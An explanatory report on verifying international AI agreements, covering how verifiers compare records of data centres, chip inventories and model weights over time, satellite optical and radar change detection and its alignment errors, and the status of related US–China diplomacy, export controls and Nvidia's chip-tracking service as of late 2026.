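# Detecting changes in data centres, chip stocks and model weights for AI verification

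## What is monitored and what counts as a change

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to its rules. In proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), it consists largely of comparing two records of the same object. The verifier records the state of a data centre, a stock of chips or an AI model, then returns later to make a second record and look for differences. The host, a company or government that owns the object, may have a reason to hide a difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of possible checks, assumes the harder case of a well-resourced state that is trying to defeat them.

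Current AI models are neural networks, which are long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs the network on large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means using the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. Both training and inference run on AI chips, processors that perform very many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large data centre holds many thousands of them along with their cooling and power supply. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), training the most powerful systems of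 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The weights produced by such a run fit into a set of files.

Wasil and colleagues expect that an agreement would require detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) instead divide the verifier's task into confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply and confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. Comparison over time helps mostly with objects the verifier already knows about, because it requires an earlier record. Satellite archives are a partial exception, because they also cover land where no one had yet declared anything.

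### Facilities, chips and weights

Suppose an agreement limits the size of data centres, and the host has declared a site with four halls. A fifth hall is a violation if it appears without notice, but not if the host announced it in a building plan a year earlier. Both cases look the same from above, so telling them apart requires the host's declaration.

For chips, the worrying change is removal. If a rack held 64 chips in March and holds none in April, the host may have moved them to a site the verifier does not know about, or returned them to the manufacturer for repair. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and distributed training techniques increasingly let many separate sites work as one. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the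 chips once, either at the factory or through declaration and inspection, and then keeping them under observation.

Weights are monitored because a government's approval of a model after testing holds only for the weights it tested. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to establish that the weights in the evaluation are the same as those in deployment or training. If the model were trained further after the test, the result would no longer apply. It would still apply if the weights were only saved in a different file format, which can alter almost every byte of the file without changing the weights' values. The number of bytes that differ between two files is therefore a poor measure of whether the model has changed.

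### Detection, localisation, identification and attribution

A verifier can know four things about a change. Detection establishes that something differs between two records. Localisation establishes which part differs, such as a building, rack, chip or model layer. Identification establishes what kind of change it is, for example a removal or a replacement. Attribution establishes the cause, which may be a violation, maintenance or measurement noise.

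A hypothetical case shows the difference between detecting, localising, identifying and attributing a change. A host has declared 10,000 chips in four halls, and the verifier has a system that queries the chips over the network and reports only how many answer. The total falls from 10,000 in March to 9,936 in April. The verifier has detected a change, but the 64 chips that did not answer could be anywhere on the site. Counting again by hall and then by rack localises the whole shortfall to one rack in hall 3. The chips in that rack might have lost power, failed, or been replaced by another model that does not respond to the query. An inspector opens the rack and finds 64 empty slots, which identifies the change as a removal. The host explains that a coolant leak damaged the rack and that the chips are at a repair workshop. If the verifier finds all 64 serial numbers there, it can attribute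 the change to maintenance. If it finds only 40, the removal of the other 24 remains unexplained.

The steps need not come in this order. An employee who reports a diversion identifies the cause before any instrument has registered a difference. Often, not all the steps can be completed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this problem in the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from a distance but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Attributing doubtful signals would have required on-site inspections, which also created an opportunity for espionage. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and they had other disagreements. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

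Monitoring AI raises the same difficulty. Daley points out that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed under a limit may ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of how the chips are connected, and that these could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

### Baseline, snapshot and error

A snapshot is a record of a site, a stock of chips or a model at one moment. The baseline is the first trusted snapshot, against which the verifier compares later ones. A false alarm occurs when the verifier reports a change although nothing relevant has changed, and a missed change is a relevant change that the verifier fails to report. The minimum detectable change is the smallest real change that a method can distinguish from its own noise at a stated error rate. The definition includes the error rate because anyone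 can make a detector more sensitive by accepting more false alarms.

The difference between two records can be more accurate than either record. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) in January and 102 MW in June, and the verifier's meter reads 3% too high. The meter shows 103 MW and then 105.06 MW. Both readings are about 3 MW too high, but the difference between them is 2.06 MW, close to the true 2 MW, because the errors nearly cancel. If the verifier instead uses a different meter in June that reads 2% too low, it shows 99.96 MW, and the site appears to have shrunk by about 3 MW when it actually grew.

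Only errors common to both readings cancel, while random errors accumulate. If the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 MW. For normally distributed errors, a verifier who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of missed changes can reliably detect rises of about 2.3 MW (3.29 × 0.71) or more. The 2 MW rise in the example is slightly too small to detect at those error rates.

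Comparing snapshots also fails to reveal anything the host concealed before the baseline. If 200 undeclared chips were already in a locked room on the first day and they stay there, every later snapshot will match the first. The baseline therefore needs its own check, such as a physical count, before anyone relies on comparisons with it.

Before comparing two records, the verifier also has to align them, by matching pixels between two images, serial numbers between two inventories, or layers between two copies of a model. Otherwise, misalignment looks like a change in the object. Two satellite images misaligned by one pixel appear to show a change along every roof edge, and two inventories listed in different orders differ on nearly every line.

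### Changes that the host reverses

Two snapshots show only the net change between them. If the host removes 500 chips on Monday and returns them on Thursday, counts on the Sunday before and the Friday after will match. Counts that don't record serial numbers also miss the permanent replacement of 500 old chips with 500 new ones.

The chance of catching a temporary change depends on how long it lasts and how often the verifier looks. Suppose the verifier looks once in every 30 days, at a uniformly random moment that the host cannot predict, and the host makes a change that it reverses after 6 days. The chance of seeing the change is then 6/30, or 20%. (If the 6 days straddle two periods, the chance is slightly lower, but at least 19%.) Looking twice as often roughly doubles both the chance and the cost. A host that repeats the change is more likely to be caught. If the verifier picks a new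 random moment in each period, the chance that it misses all of ten such changes in ten different periods is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

These figures are upper limits. They assume that a look during the 6 days always exposes the change, which is true only if the change is well above the minimum the method can detect. They also assume that the host doesn't know when the next look will come. If it does, it can fit any change shorter than the interval between looks into that interval, and the 20% drops to zero. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes this objection to an American bill against chip smuggling. One of the security measures the bill would accept is "periodic" on-site audits, and periodic audits can be announced in advance. The objection is sound regardless of the author's credentials, because a host with notice can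 move the incriminating objects before the audit.

Long violations are easier to detect. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of computing as thousands of AI chips over multiple months, and a run of that length cannot fall entirely between two monthly checks. It may still finish before anyone acts. Daley objects that a regime which finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Copying is a special problem for snapshots because it leaves the original weight file unchanged.

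Continuous monitoring keeps an unbroken record instead of relying on occasional checks, such as with a camera on the door of a chip hall or a meter that logs power use. The camera would record chips that leave on Monday and return on Thursday. Scher and Thiergart propose using security cameras after an initial count. Real systems tend to combine continuous monitoring with periodic checks. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from the chip designer Nvidia, uses a small program that data-centre operators install on their servers. According to Nvidia, it streams readings on power, temperature and errors in near real time, but the cryptographic checks that a chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered run daily or on demand. These checks can miss an alteration made and reversed between them, and continuous monitoring can miss anything that happens while a camera or data link is down.

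An unbroken record also reveals more about the host. Daley argues that even a series of summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A host that might accept a monthly visit therefore has reason to refuse a permanent feed.

### What is in force and what is proposed

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force appears to require a host to let a verifier compare the state of its data centres, chips or models over time. In August, Daley treated a monitored agreement between the United States and China as hypothetical, and it remained so after the autumn's diplomacy. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's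 name for AI). They have also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he did not mention the two countries monitoring each other's chips or data centres.

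The San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain accord in VOA's headline, commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. It is meant to protect supplies among friendly countries and has no reported provision for them to inspect one another's computing.

Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The one-page accord commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The companies have since agreed to engage the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*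 reports, citing Reuters. An auditor could choose to compare snapshots of a model, but the reported terms do not require it.

American export controls come closer to compulsory monitoring, though they are one country's rules and not an agreement. A rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule does not track the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, the bill that Rehman criticised, would go further by having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December for inclusion in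 the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

Nvidia has meanwhile introduced its own monitoring. In December 2025 it described its forthcoming fleet-monitoring software as optional and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but that figure is little evidence of how well it would work against a determined smuggler. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a starting date for the requirement nor the exact method of establishing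 location.

Fleet Intelligence is deployed as a commercial service and is gaining a second use in export control. Satellite imagery is also an established tool. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses it to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger measures, such as sensors attached to the chips. Many of the technologies behind those stronger measures do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested.

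Most of the other methods are still proposals, including energy monitoring as a treaty check and ping-based location, which estimates where a chip is from the time its signals take to reach servers at known places. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rates ping-based location, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most feasible way to verify location, but warns of significant shortcomings. For weights, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of a check that runs inside secure chips to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand a state attacker. Radio-wave fingerprints of rooms remain experimental, and are not among the ten methods of Wasil and colleagues or the six main layers of Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres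 and counting chips at once, provided that the host lets them in.

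## How two satellite images are aligned and compared

An optical satellite image is a grid of numbers, each recording how much light reached the sensor from one patch of ground. The width of that patch is the pixel size, also called the ground sample distance. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) lists a pixel size of 0.31 m for WorldView-3, one of the sharpest commercial satellites. At 0.3 m, a 12 m lorry is 40 pixels long and a 0.9 m rooftop fan is three pixels wide.

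The baseline and the later image differ in grid and lighting, so a verifier can't find changes just by subtracting one from the other. Software first has to align the images so that the same pixel shows the same spot on the ground, which is called co-registration, and then correct for differences in brightness.

### From two images to a map of changes

Aligning two images starts with correcting for terrain. A satellite seldom looks straight down, and from an angle a hilltop appears farther from the satellite than it really is. Software corrects for this using the viewing angle and a model of ground heights, which is called orthorectification. Errors in the modelled heights shift pixels in the corrected image. If the model puts the ground 5 m too low and the satellite looks from 25 degrees off vertical, the pixel is about 2.3 m (5 × tan 25°) out of place, or nearly eight pixels.

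Next, the software finds features that appear in both images, such as road junctions and the corners of old walls. It measures the offset of each and calculates the shift, rotation and stretching that bring most of them together. The points need to cover the whole site, because a good fit in one part doesn't guarantee a good fit in another. *Self-Calibrating Dense Displacement Fields for Reliable Co-Registration of Large Optical Satellite Imagery* (2026) warns that a method can align half a scene perfectly and be wrong by 100 pixels in the other half. If the good half is slightly larger, the median error for the whole scene is still close to zero. A verifier should therefore check the alignment separately in each part of the site, using points that were left out of the fit.

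Moving an image by a fraction of a pixel puts the new pixel centres between the old ones, so the software has to calculate new values from the neighbouring pixels, a step called resampling. For example, a new pixel halfway between a roof pixel with a brightness of 200 and a ground pixel with a brightness of 100 may get a value of 150. Resampling blurs edges in the image that moved but not in the other, which leaves faint differences along every edge even when the alignment is perfect.

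The software then equalises brightness. The later image may be brighter overall because the sun was higher or the air clearer. If unchanged roads and roofs are 20% brighter, dividing the whole later image by 1.2 removes most of the difference.

*ChangeDINO* (2025), a paper on detecting changes to buildings, describes the conventional ways to compare aligned images. The simplest are to subtract one image from the other or divide one by the other, pixel by pixel. Change vector analysis combines the differences in several colour bands into a single distance. Post-classification comparison assigns every pixel in each image to a class, such as roof, soil or vegetation, and then compares the classes. This identifies the kind of change, for example from soil to roof, but classification errors carry over into the comparison. If the software classifies 95% of pixels correctly in each image and the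 errors are independent, both labels are right for only about 90% of pixels.

Finally, the verifier sets a threshold, the smallest difference that counts as a change. At 0.3 m per pixel, an image of a site measuring 1 km by 1 km has about 11 million pixels. If the noise in the differences follows a normal distribution and the threshold is three standard deviations in either direction, 0.27% of unchanged pixels will exceed it, producing about 30,000 false alarms. Requiring a group of adjacent pixels to exceed the threshold removes nearly all of these false alarms, because random noise rarely affects many neighbours at once, but it also limits how small a change the method can report. It does little against misalignment and shadows, which alter whole groups of adjacent pixels.

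### How much misalignment matters

Analysts estimate a data centre's capacity from equipment such as cooling units. In an image with 0.3 m pixels, a square cooling unit 2.4 m wide is 8 pixels wide and covers 64 pixels. If the second image sits one pixel too far east, a strip of 8 pixels along one side of the unit seems to have changed from cooling unit to bare roof, and a strip of 8 pixels along the opposite side seems to have changed from bare roof to cooling unit. These 16 falsely changed pixels equal a quarter of the unit's area. If the image sits one pixel too far both east and north, the number rises to 30, nearly half the unit's area.

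For a shift in one direction, the false change as a share of the object's area is twice the shift divided by the object's width. A hall 120 m wide measures 400 pixels across, so the same one-pixel error produces false change equal to only 0.5% of its area. A verifier looking for a new hall can therefore tolerate a misalignment that would ruin a comparison of rooftop equipment. Misalignment is also recognisable because it leaves thin strips on the same two opposite sides of every object, whereas a removed cooling unit leaves a solid patch.

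Specialists often quote a fifth of a pixel as the largest tolerable misalignment. In *The Impact of Misregistration on Change Detection*, Townshend, Justice and colleagues (1992) compared an index of green vegetation across images of seven areas. They used Landsat satellite images, degraded to imitate pixels of 250 m and 500 m. They first shifted each image against itself, so that any difference came from misalignment alone, and found marked effects even from shifts of less than a pixel. They then shifted pairs of images from different dates. In the four densely vegetated areas, a one-pixel shift produced an error equivalent to more than 50% of the real differences between the dates, and keeping the error to 10% required alignment to within 0.2 pixels. In the three semi-arid areas, where vegetation was sparser, alignment to within 0.5 to 1 pixel was enough.

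Dai and Khorram (1998), in *The effects of image misregistration*, ran a similar simulation on Landsat images with pixels of about 30 m. They measured how accurately a detector combining several colour bands found changes in land cover as misalignment grew. To keep the error below 10%, they needed alignment to better than a fifth of a pixel. The near-infrared band, in which healthy vegetation is bright, was the most sensitive to misalignment.

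Both studies put the tolerable misalignment at a fifth of a pixel, but only for some landscapes. The tolerance was two and a half to five times as large in the three dry areas, because they had less fine detail to misalign. Neither study tested images in which single machines are visible. The formula above gives a false change of 10% at a shift of 0.4 pixels for the cooling unit, and at 0.2 pixels for a unit half as wide. The verifier should therefore base the tolerance on the smallest object that matters.

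An alignment tolerance set in pixels is harder to meet with sharper images. A tolerance of a fifth of a pixel is 50 m for 250 m pixels but only 6 cm for 0.3 m pixels. Coulter (2005) considers pixel-level alignment of high-resolution images costly and often impractical, and concludes that changes as small as the finest visible details are likely to go undetected. An object can therefore be clearly visible in both images but too small to compare reliably by automatic methods.

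One remedy is to let the alignment vary slightly from place to place, as Theiler and Wohlberg (2011) propose in *Local Co-Registration Adjustment for Anomalous Change Detection*. In a simple version, the software compares each pixel in one image with several in the other, all within a pixel or two of the expected position, and keeps the smallest difference. The strips along the edges of the cooling unit then mostly disappear, because a good match exists nearby. The missing unit remains visible, because no small shift makes bare roof match machinery. Another approach is to outline whole objects and compare those instead of pixels. Chen, Zhao and Powers (2014), in *Assessment of the image misregistration effects on object-based change detection*, caution that alignment is still critical with this method, partly because the objects vary in size.

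### Why rooftops need their own alignment

Two satellite images aligned at ground level can still show a roof in different places if they were taken from different angles. Seen from 25 degrees off vertical, a roof 20 m above the ground appears displaced by 20 × tan 25°, or about 9.3 m, which is 31 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel. If the baseline image was taken from directly overhead and the later one from 25 degrees off vertical, every cooling unit on that roof would seem to have moved by almost four times its own width.

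Ordinary orthorectification does not solve this, because most terrain models include only the height of the ground, not of buildings. A model that includes buildings can move the roof back to its proper place, but the ground that the building hid from the satellite is still missing from the image.

The displacement cancels if the satellite looks from the same direction and angle both times. For a roof 20 m high, viewing angles of 25 and 20 degrees from the same side leave an offset of about 2 m, or seven pixels. The angles have to agree to within about 0.7 degrees to keep the offset below one pixel. If the satellite looks from 25 degrees on opposite sides, the two displacements add up to 62 pixels. When no matching pair exists, the verifier can align each roof separately, using points on the roof itself such as its corners and parapets. A campus with buildings of different heights needs a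 separate correction for each height.

Walls are a further difficulty, because an oblique image shows one or two of a building's walls and an image from the other side shows the opposite ones. Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection*, included 2,283 pairs of oblique aerial images to test whether software can distinguish these displaced walls from real construction. *Building Change Detection in Earthquake* (2026) deals with the same problem in 1,656 pairs of small images from the WorldView-2 satellite, and adds a component to the detector that estimates and corrects the offsets.

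Displacement can also help reveal added height. If two images share a viewing angle of 25 degrees and the host adds a 5 m storey between the two dates, the roof shifts by about 2.3 m in the later image. Seen from directly above, the same addition might look like only a new roof surface.

### Shadows, seasons, snow and cloud

A building 20 m high casts a shadow 20 m long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and about 35 m long when it is at 30 degrees. The extra 15 m covers about 49 pixels, enough to look like a new structure or hide a real one. Many imaging satellites therefore follow orbits that pass over each site at roughly the same local time. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues explain in *Detection via Persistence* that passes in mid-morning and mid-afternoon limit the variation in light and shadow but provide only about one image a week.

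Shadows change with the seasons even when images are taken at the same hour. At 40 degrees north, a building with a noon shadow of about 6 m in late June has one of about 40 m in late December. A June image is therefore best compared with one from an earlier June. This also reduces differences in vegetation and soil moisture, although the ground will still look different if a wet spring follows a dry one.

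Snow makes roofs, roads and bare soil almost equally bright, which creates false differences across the whole site and hides real ones. Correcting the brightness cannot recover what lies beneath. Cloud blocks the view entirely, and its shadow darkens ground that is otherwise visible. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* includes screening for snow, cloud and cloud shadow among the steps that need further automation as the number of images grows. Pixels excluded by screening are unobserved, so if cloud covered 30% of a site, a verifier's report of no change applies only to the other 70%.

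In May 2018, Haddal and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and two private companies ordered images of an industrial plant under construction from seven commercial providers over two weeks. The images differed in pixel size, alignment, light and viewing angle. In fewer than 50 images, including some from archives, the team could see thousands of changes in car parks, storage areas, living quarters and working facilities, but they analysed only a fraction of them. Many of these changes were real, but a parked bus is a false alarm for a verifier looking for new construction. More frequent images give a host less time to make and reverse a change unnoticed, but they also increase the number of differences that someone has to explain.

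### Neural networks that tolerate misalignment

Neural networks now do much of the comparing in research on satellite images. Developers train a network on many pairs of images, with the changes marked by people, and it learns to ignore other differences. Tomanič and colleagues tested ten networks on ten collections of image pairs under identical conditions. Older and simpler designs often did better than recent ones when the comparison included how much computation each needed. They also describe an audit by Corley and colleagues, which found that about 85% of the test images in a popular version of one building dataset were also in its training set. Because networks had already trained on most of the test images, they scored far better on them than they would on a new site.

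All ten collections consist of image pairs that were already aligned. According to *Exploring Generalizable Pre-training for Real-world Change Detection via Geometric Estimation* (2025), the vast majority of research on change detection likewise assumes accurately matched images. In *Non-Registration Change Detection* (2025), Shan, Zhou and colleagues distorted aligned images to imitate eight real situations in which alignment fails, and reported "catastrophic damage" to leading methods.

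Some newer networks lose less accuracy when the images are misaligned. *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) tests a network that swaps parts of its internal representations of the two images instead of subtracting one from the other. The score is the area where reported and real changes overlap, as a percentage of the area covered by either. On a collection of building images, the score fell only from 86.25% to 83.23% when the second image was shifted by 8 pixels. On images of lakes and rivers, it fell from 84.64% to 72.30% with a shift of 6 pixels. These figures are too favourable for a verifier, because the network was trained on images with exactly the same shift as the test images, and anyone who knew the shift in advance could simply undo it.

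A harder test applies the shift only after training. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) did this with images from before and after disasters. A component designed to find displaced features gave only limited protection by itself, and the network also needed shifted examples during training.

Other researchers correct the alignment as part of the comparison. *DiffRegCD* (2025) estimates the alignment and the changes together, and keeps more than 80% of its original performance under artificial shifts, rotations and changes of scale. That figure comes from street-level photographs, so it may not carry over to satellite images. *Morphing Through Time* (2025) adds a separate alignment step that works with existing detectors. It uses a generative model to bridge the difference in appearance between the two dates,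 which makes points in the two images easier to match. The step reduced alignment errors by up to 90% but raised the accuracy of the detected changes by at most 5 points on a scale of 100, so much of the remaining error evidently has other causes.

A network that has learned to ignore shifts of 8 pixels between images may also miss a generator that the host has moved by 2.4 m. None of these tests involved a host trying to exploit this weakness.

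### Comparing radar images

Radar works in darkness and through most cloud. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it receives along its path into a sharp image. For each pixel, it records the echo's amplitude (its strength) and phase (the point in its cycle that the wave has reached on return). The phase depends on the distance the wave has travelled.

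Analysts compare amplitude images much as they compare optical ones, usually by dividing one by the other. Metal objects reflect radar strongly, so a crane or container that arrives between two passes tends to appear as a bright spot. The images are grainy because every pixel contains many small reflectors whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another. This grain, called speckle, makes single pixels unreliable. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces speckle but blurs small objects.

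Comparing a radar image with an optical one is less precise. *High-Resolution Flood Mapping With Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 via Misalignment-Robust Cross-Sensor Learning* (2026) found that the same landmark could be up to 20 m, or two 10 m pixels, apart in images from a European radar satellite and its optical counterpart. A network trained to tolerate such offsets can still map a flood, but 20 m is more than eight times the width of the cooling unit. Buildings are also hard to match because they lean away from the satellite in an optical image but towards it in a radar image. They lean towards the radar satellite because the top of a wall is closer to it than the base, so the echo from the top returns sooner.

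Coherent change detection uses the phase as well as the amplitude. It measures how similar the two radar signals are within a small window of pixels. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) gives the usual estimate of this similarity, the coherence, whose magnitude is

|γ| = |Σ M S\*| / √(Σ |M|² × Σ |S|²)

Here M and S are the signals of the same pixel in the first and second images. Each is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. Multiplying M by S\*, the mirror image of S, gives an arrow whose angle is the difference between the two phases. The sums run over all pixels in the window, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

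If the phase changes by 40 degrees in every pixel of a four-pixel window with equal amplitudes, the four arrows point the same way and the coherence is 1. This can happen when the whole surface has risen slightly or the satellite has passed a little farther away. If the phase is unchanged in three pixels but has changed by 180 degrees in the fourth, the fourth arrow cancels one of the others and the coherence is 2/4, or 0.5. If the phases have changed by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, all the arrows cancel and the coherence is 0. Low coherence therefore means that the small reflectors on the surface have changed relative to one another.

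A larger window makes a change easier to detect but harder to locate precisely. Random arrows seldom cancel exactly, so even a completely altered surface has an average coherence of about 0.3 in a window of 3 × 3 independent pixels. In a 9 × 9 window this falls to about 0.1, which makes the altered surface easier to distinguish from undisturbed ground. But the 9 × 9 window also blurs the result across a greater width, which is 2.25 m for 0.25 m pixels and 90 m for 10 m pixels.

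### What coherence reveals and what spoils it

Coherence responds to changes far smaller than a pixel. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) gives the relevant scale as the radar's wavelength, between 1 and 30 cm. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, a stone that moves 8 mm towards the satellite shortens the wave's round trip by 16 mm, about half a wavelength, which shifts the phase of its echo by about 180 degrees. A lorry crossing a gravel yard moves thousands of stones by different amounts, so the coherence falls along its track, though an optical image may show no difference.

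Coherence can therefore reveal a delivery even when the lorry came and went between two optical images and appears in neither, but it cannot show what the lorry carried.

Undisturbed places can lose coherence too. *Beyond Backscatter* (2026) describes overall coherence as a product of factors including radar noise, differences in viewing geometry, scattering within a volume such as a tree canopy, and changes over time. If three of these factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.36, and that number alone doesn't show which factor caused the loss.

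Vegetation often causes a loss of coherence, because wind moves leaves and branches between passes. *High-Resolution Forest Mapping from L-Band Interferometric SAR Time Series using Deep Learning* (2025) fitted curves to this loss over northern Spain and found decay times from 1 to 45 days. Rain changes soil moisture, which alters the depth and strength of the reflection, and heavy rain also moves loose particles. Farming and parked cars cause the same loss of coherence as the activity a verifier might be looking for.

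Different orbits also spoil the comparison because each pixel combines echoes from many reflectors, and the distances to them change by different amounts when the satellite's position changes. The echoes then add up differently even if nothing on the ground has moved, and coherence disappears when the two positions are far enough apart. The verifier therefore has to wait until the same satellite, or one with matching radar, returns to almost the same track. A longer wait gives wind and rain more time to disturb the surface. Poor co-registration also lowers coherence, because the formula then compares signals from different patches of ground.

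To separate a disturbance from normal decay, the verifier can compare coherence over the period in question with coherence over an earlier quiet period of the same length. *On the Detectability of Conflict* (2020), a study of the Rohingya conflict in Myanmar, compared pairs of radar images in this way. The researchers expected coherence to rise as concrete and metal structures replaced thatched houses and bare earth. They applied a threshold to the coherence to track the construction of a transit camp, regardless of cloud. A rise in coherence can be as informative as a fall, because ground under construction changes from pass to pass and becomes stable once it is covered with finished concrete.

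### Radar examples from arms control

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose using satellites instead of on-site inspections to verify limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists published their report in November 2025, three months before the last treaty limiting the two arsenals was due to expire. Several of their examples involve radar.

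At Yelnya in Russia, coherent change detection over a few days revealed the tracks of military vehicles in fields near a base before the invasion of Ukraine. A coherence image from May 2023 of an electricity substation in the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, shows dark tracks left by vehicles, and possibly by people on foot, during construction and maintenance. Compacted sand covers the site, and Morić and Korda note that this sand keeps its coherence better than some other materials while undisturbed and shows disturbances more clearly.

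Their example from the Dyagilevo air base in Russia concerns aircraft rather than the ground. An algorithm detected and classified aeroplanes and helicopters in radar images from 2020, and small changes between satellite passes can show whether a parked aircraft has moved. A count would miss the swap of one bomber for another of the same type, but this method could reveal it because the new aircraft will not be parked within millimetres of the old one's position.

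Morić and Korda present these cases as illustrations and give no rates of false alarms or missed changes. They also report that the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks coherence over time to detect undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities between observations, which is firmer evidence that the method is useful in practice. With longer series of images and more complex processing, radar can measure ground movements down to millimetres, including subsidence that may indicate underground work.

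A cooperative host could make its site easier to monitor. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them that a lorry would move but the wind would not. Metal corner reflectors beside a road would reveal displacements of millimetres. They do not expect such measures to detect everything, since satellites still lack continuous real-time coverage and may miss a transfer of only a few weapons.

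Data centres would be a harder case than a weapons store under lockdown, because lorries deliver spare parts, fuel and food every week and leave few tracks on asphalt. Coherence is more useful at an entrance that the host has declared closed, where any track needs an explanation.

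## What satellite images reveal about a data centre

Optical satellite images show how far construction of a data centre has progressed and what power and cooling equipment surrounds its halls. Analysts use that equipment to estimate how much computing the site can support. Once the roof is on, the racks and chips are hidden from view.

### From cleared land to turning fans

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using the stages of construction as a checklist for judging how far a project has advanced. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and cladding. Towards the end, they install cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning follows.

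Free satellite images are enough to follow the early stages of construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide images with 10 m pixels, so a 100,000 m² site covers 1,000 pixels. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute compiles its public database of AI data centres, calls these images useful for working out when land was cleared and buildings appeared, because they are frequent and up to date.

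Identifying equipment requires sharper images than Sentinel-2 provides. The Federation of American Scientists considers 0.5 m pixels sufficient for recognising data halls, substations and generators. Epoch AI prefers pixels of 0.3 m or less for counting the fans on cooling units. A large fan 5.5 m across is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel, but it is 11 pixels wide at 0.5 m and 18 at 0.3 m. Air-cooled chillers, which are boxy units that blow air over coils of refrigerant, have much smaller fans that are distinct only in the sharpest images.

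A warehouse can have the same large footprint and pale, flat roof as a data hall. Epoch AI distinguishes them by looking for cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it and a substation nearby. The substation is a less reliable sign in China and the United Arab Emirates, where it may be indoors. A building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

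Images taken after the foundations are laid and before the roof goes on may also reveal the layout of the hall. The Federation suggests that analysts could use the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks the finished building will hold. Once the roof is on, a verifier can do this only if a satellite happened to take a sharp picture during that period, so it is worth searching the archives as soon as a host declares a site.

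Cooling equipment can be installed before any chips are running, so Epoch AI looks for coloured fringes on the fans, which show that they are turning. Many satellites record the colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade is in a different position in each colour. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* keeps its estimate of the computing power in use at zero because only a few fans had fringes and construction equipment was still on the site. Both conclusions are judgements, because engineers also run the fans when they test a cooling system.

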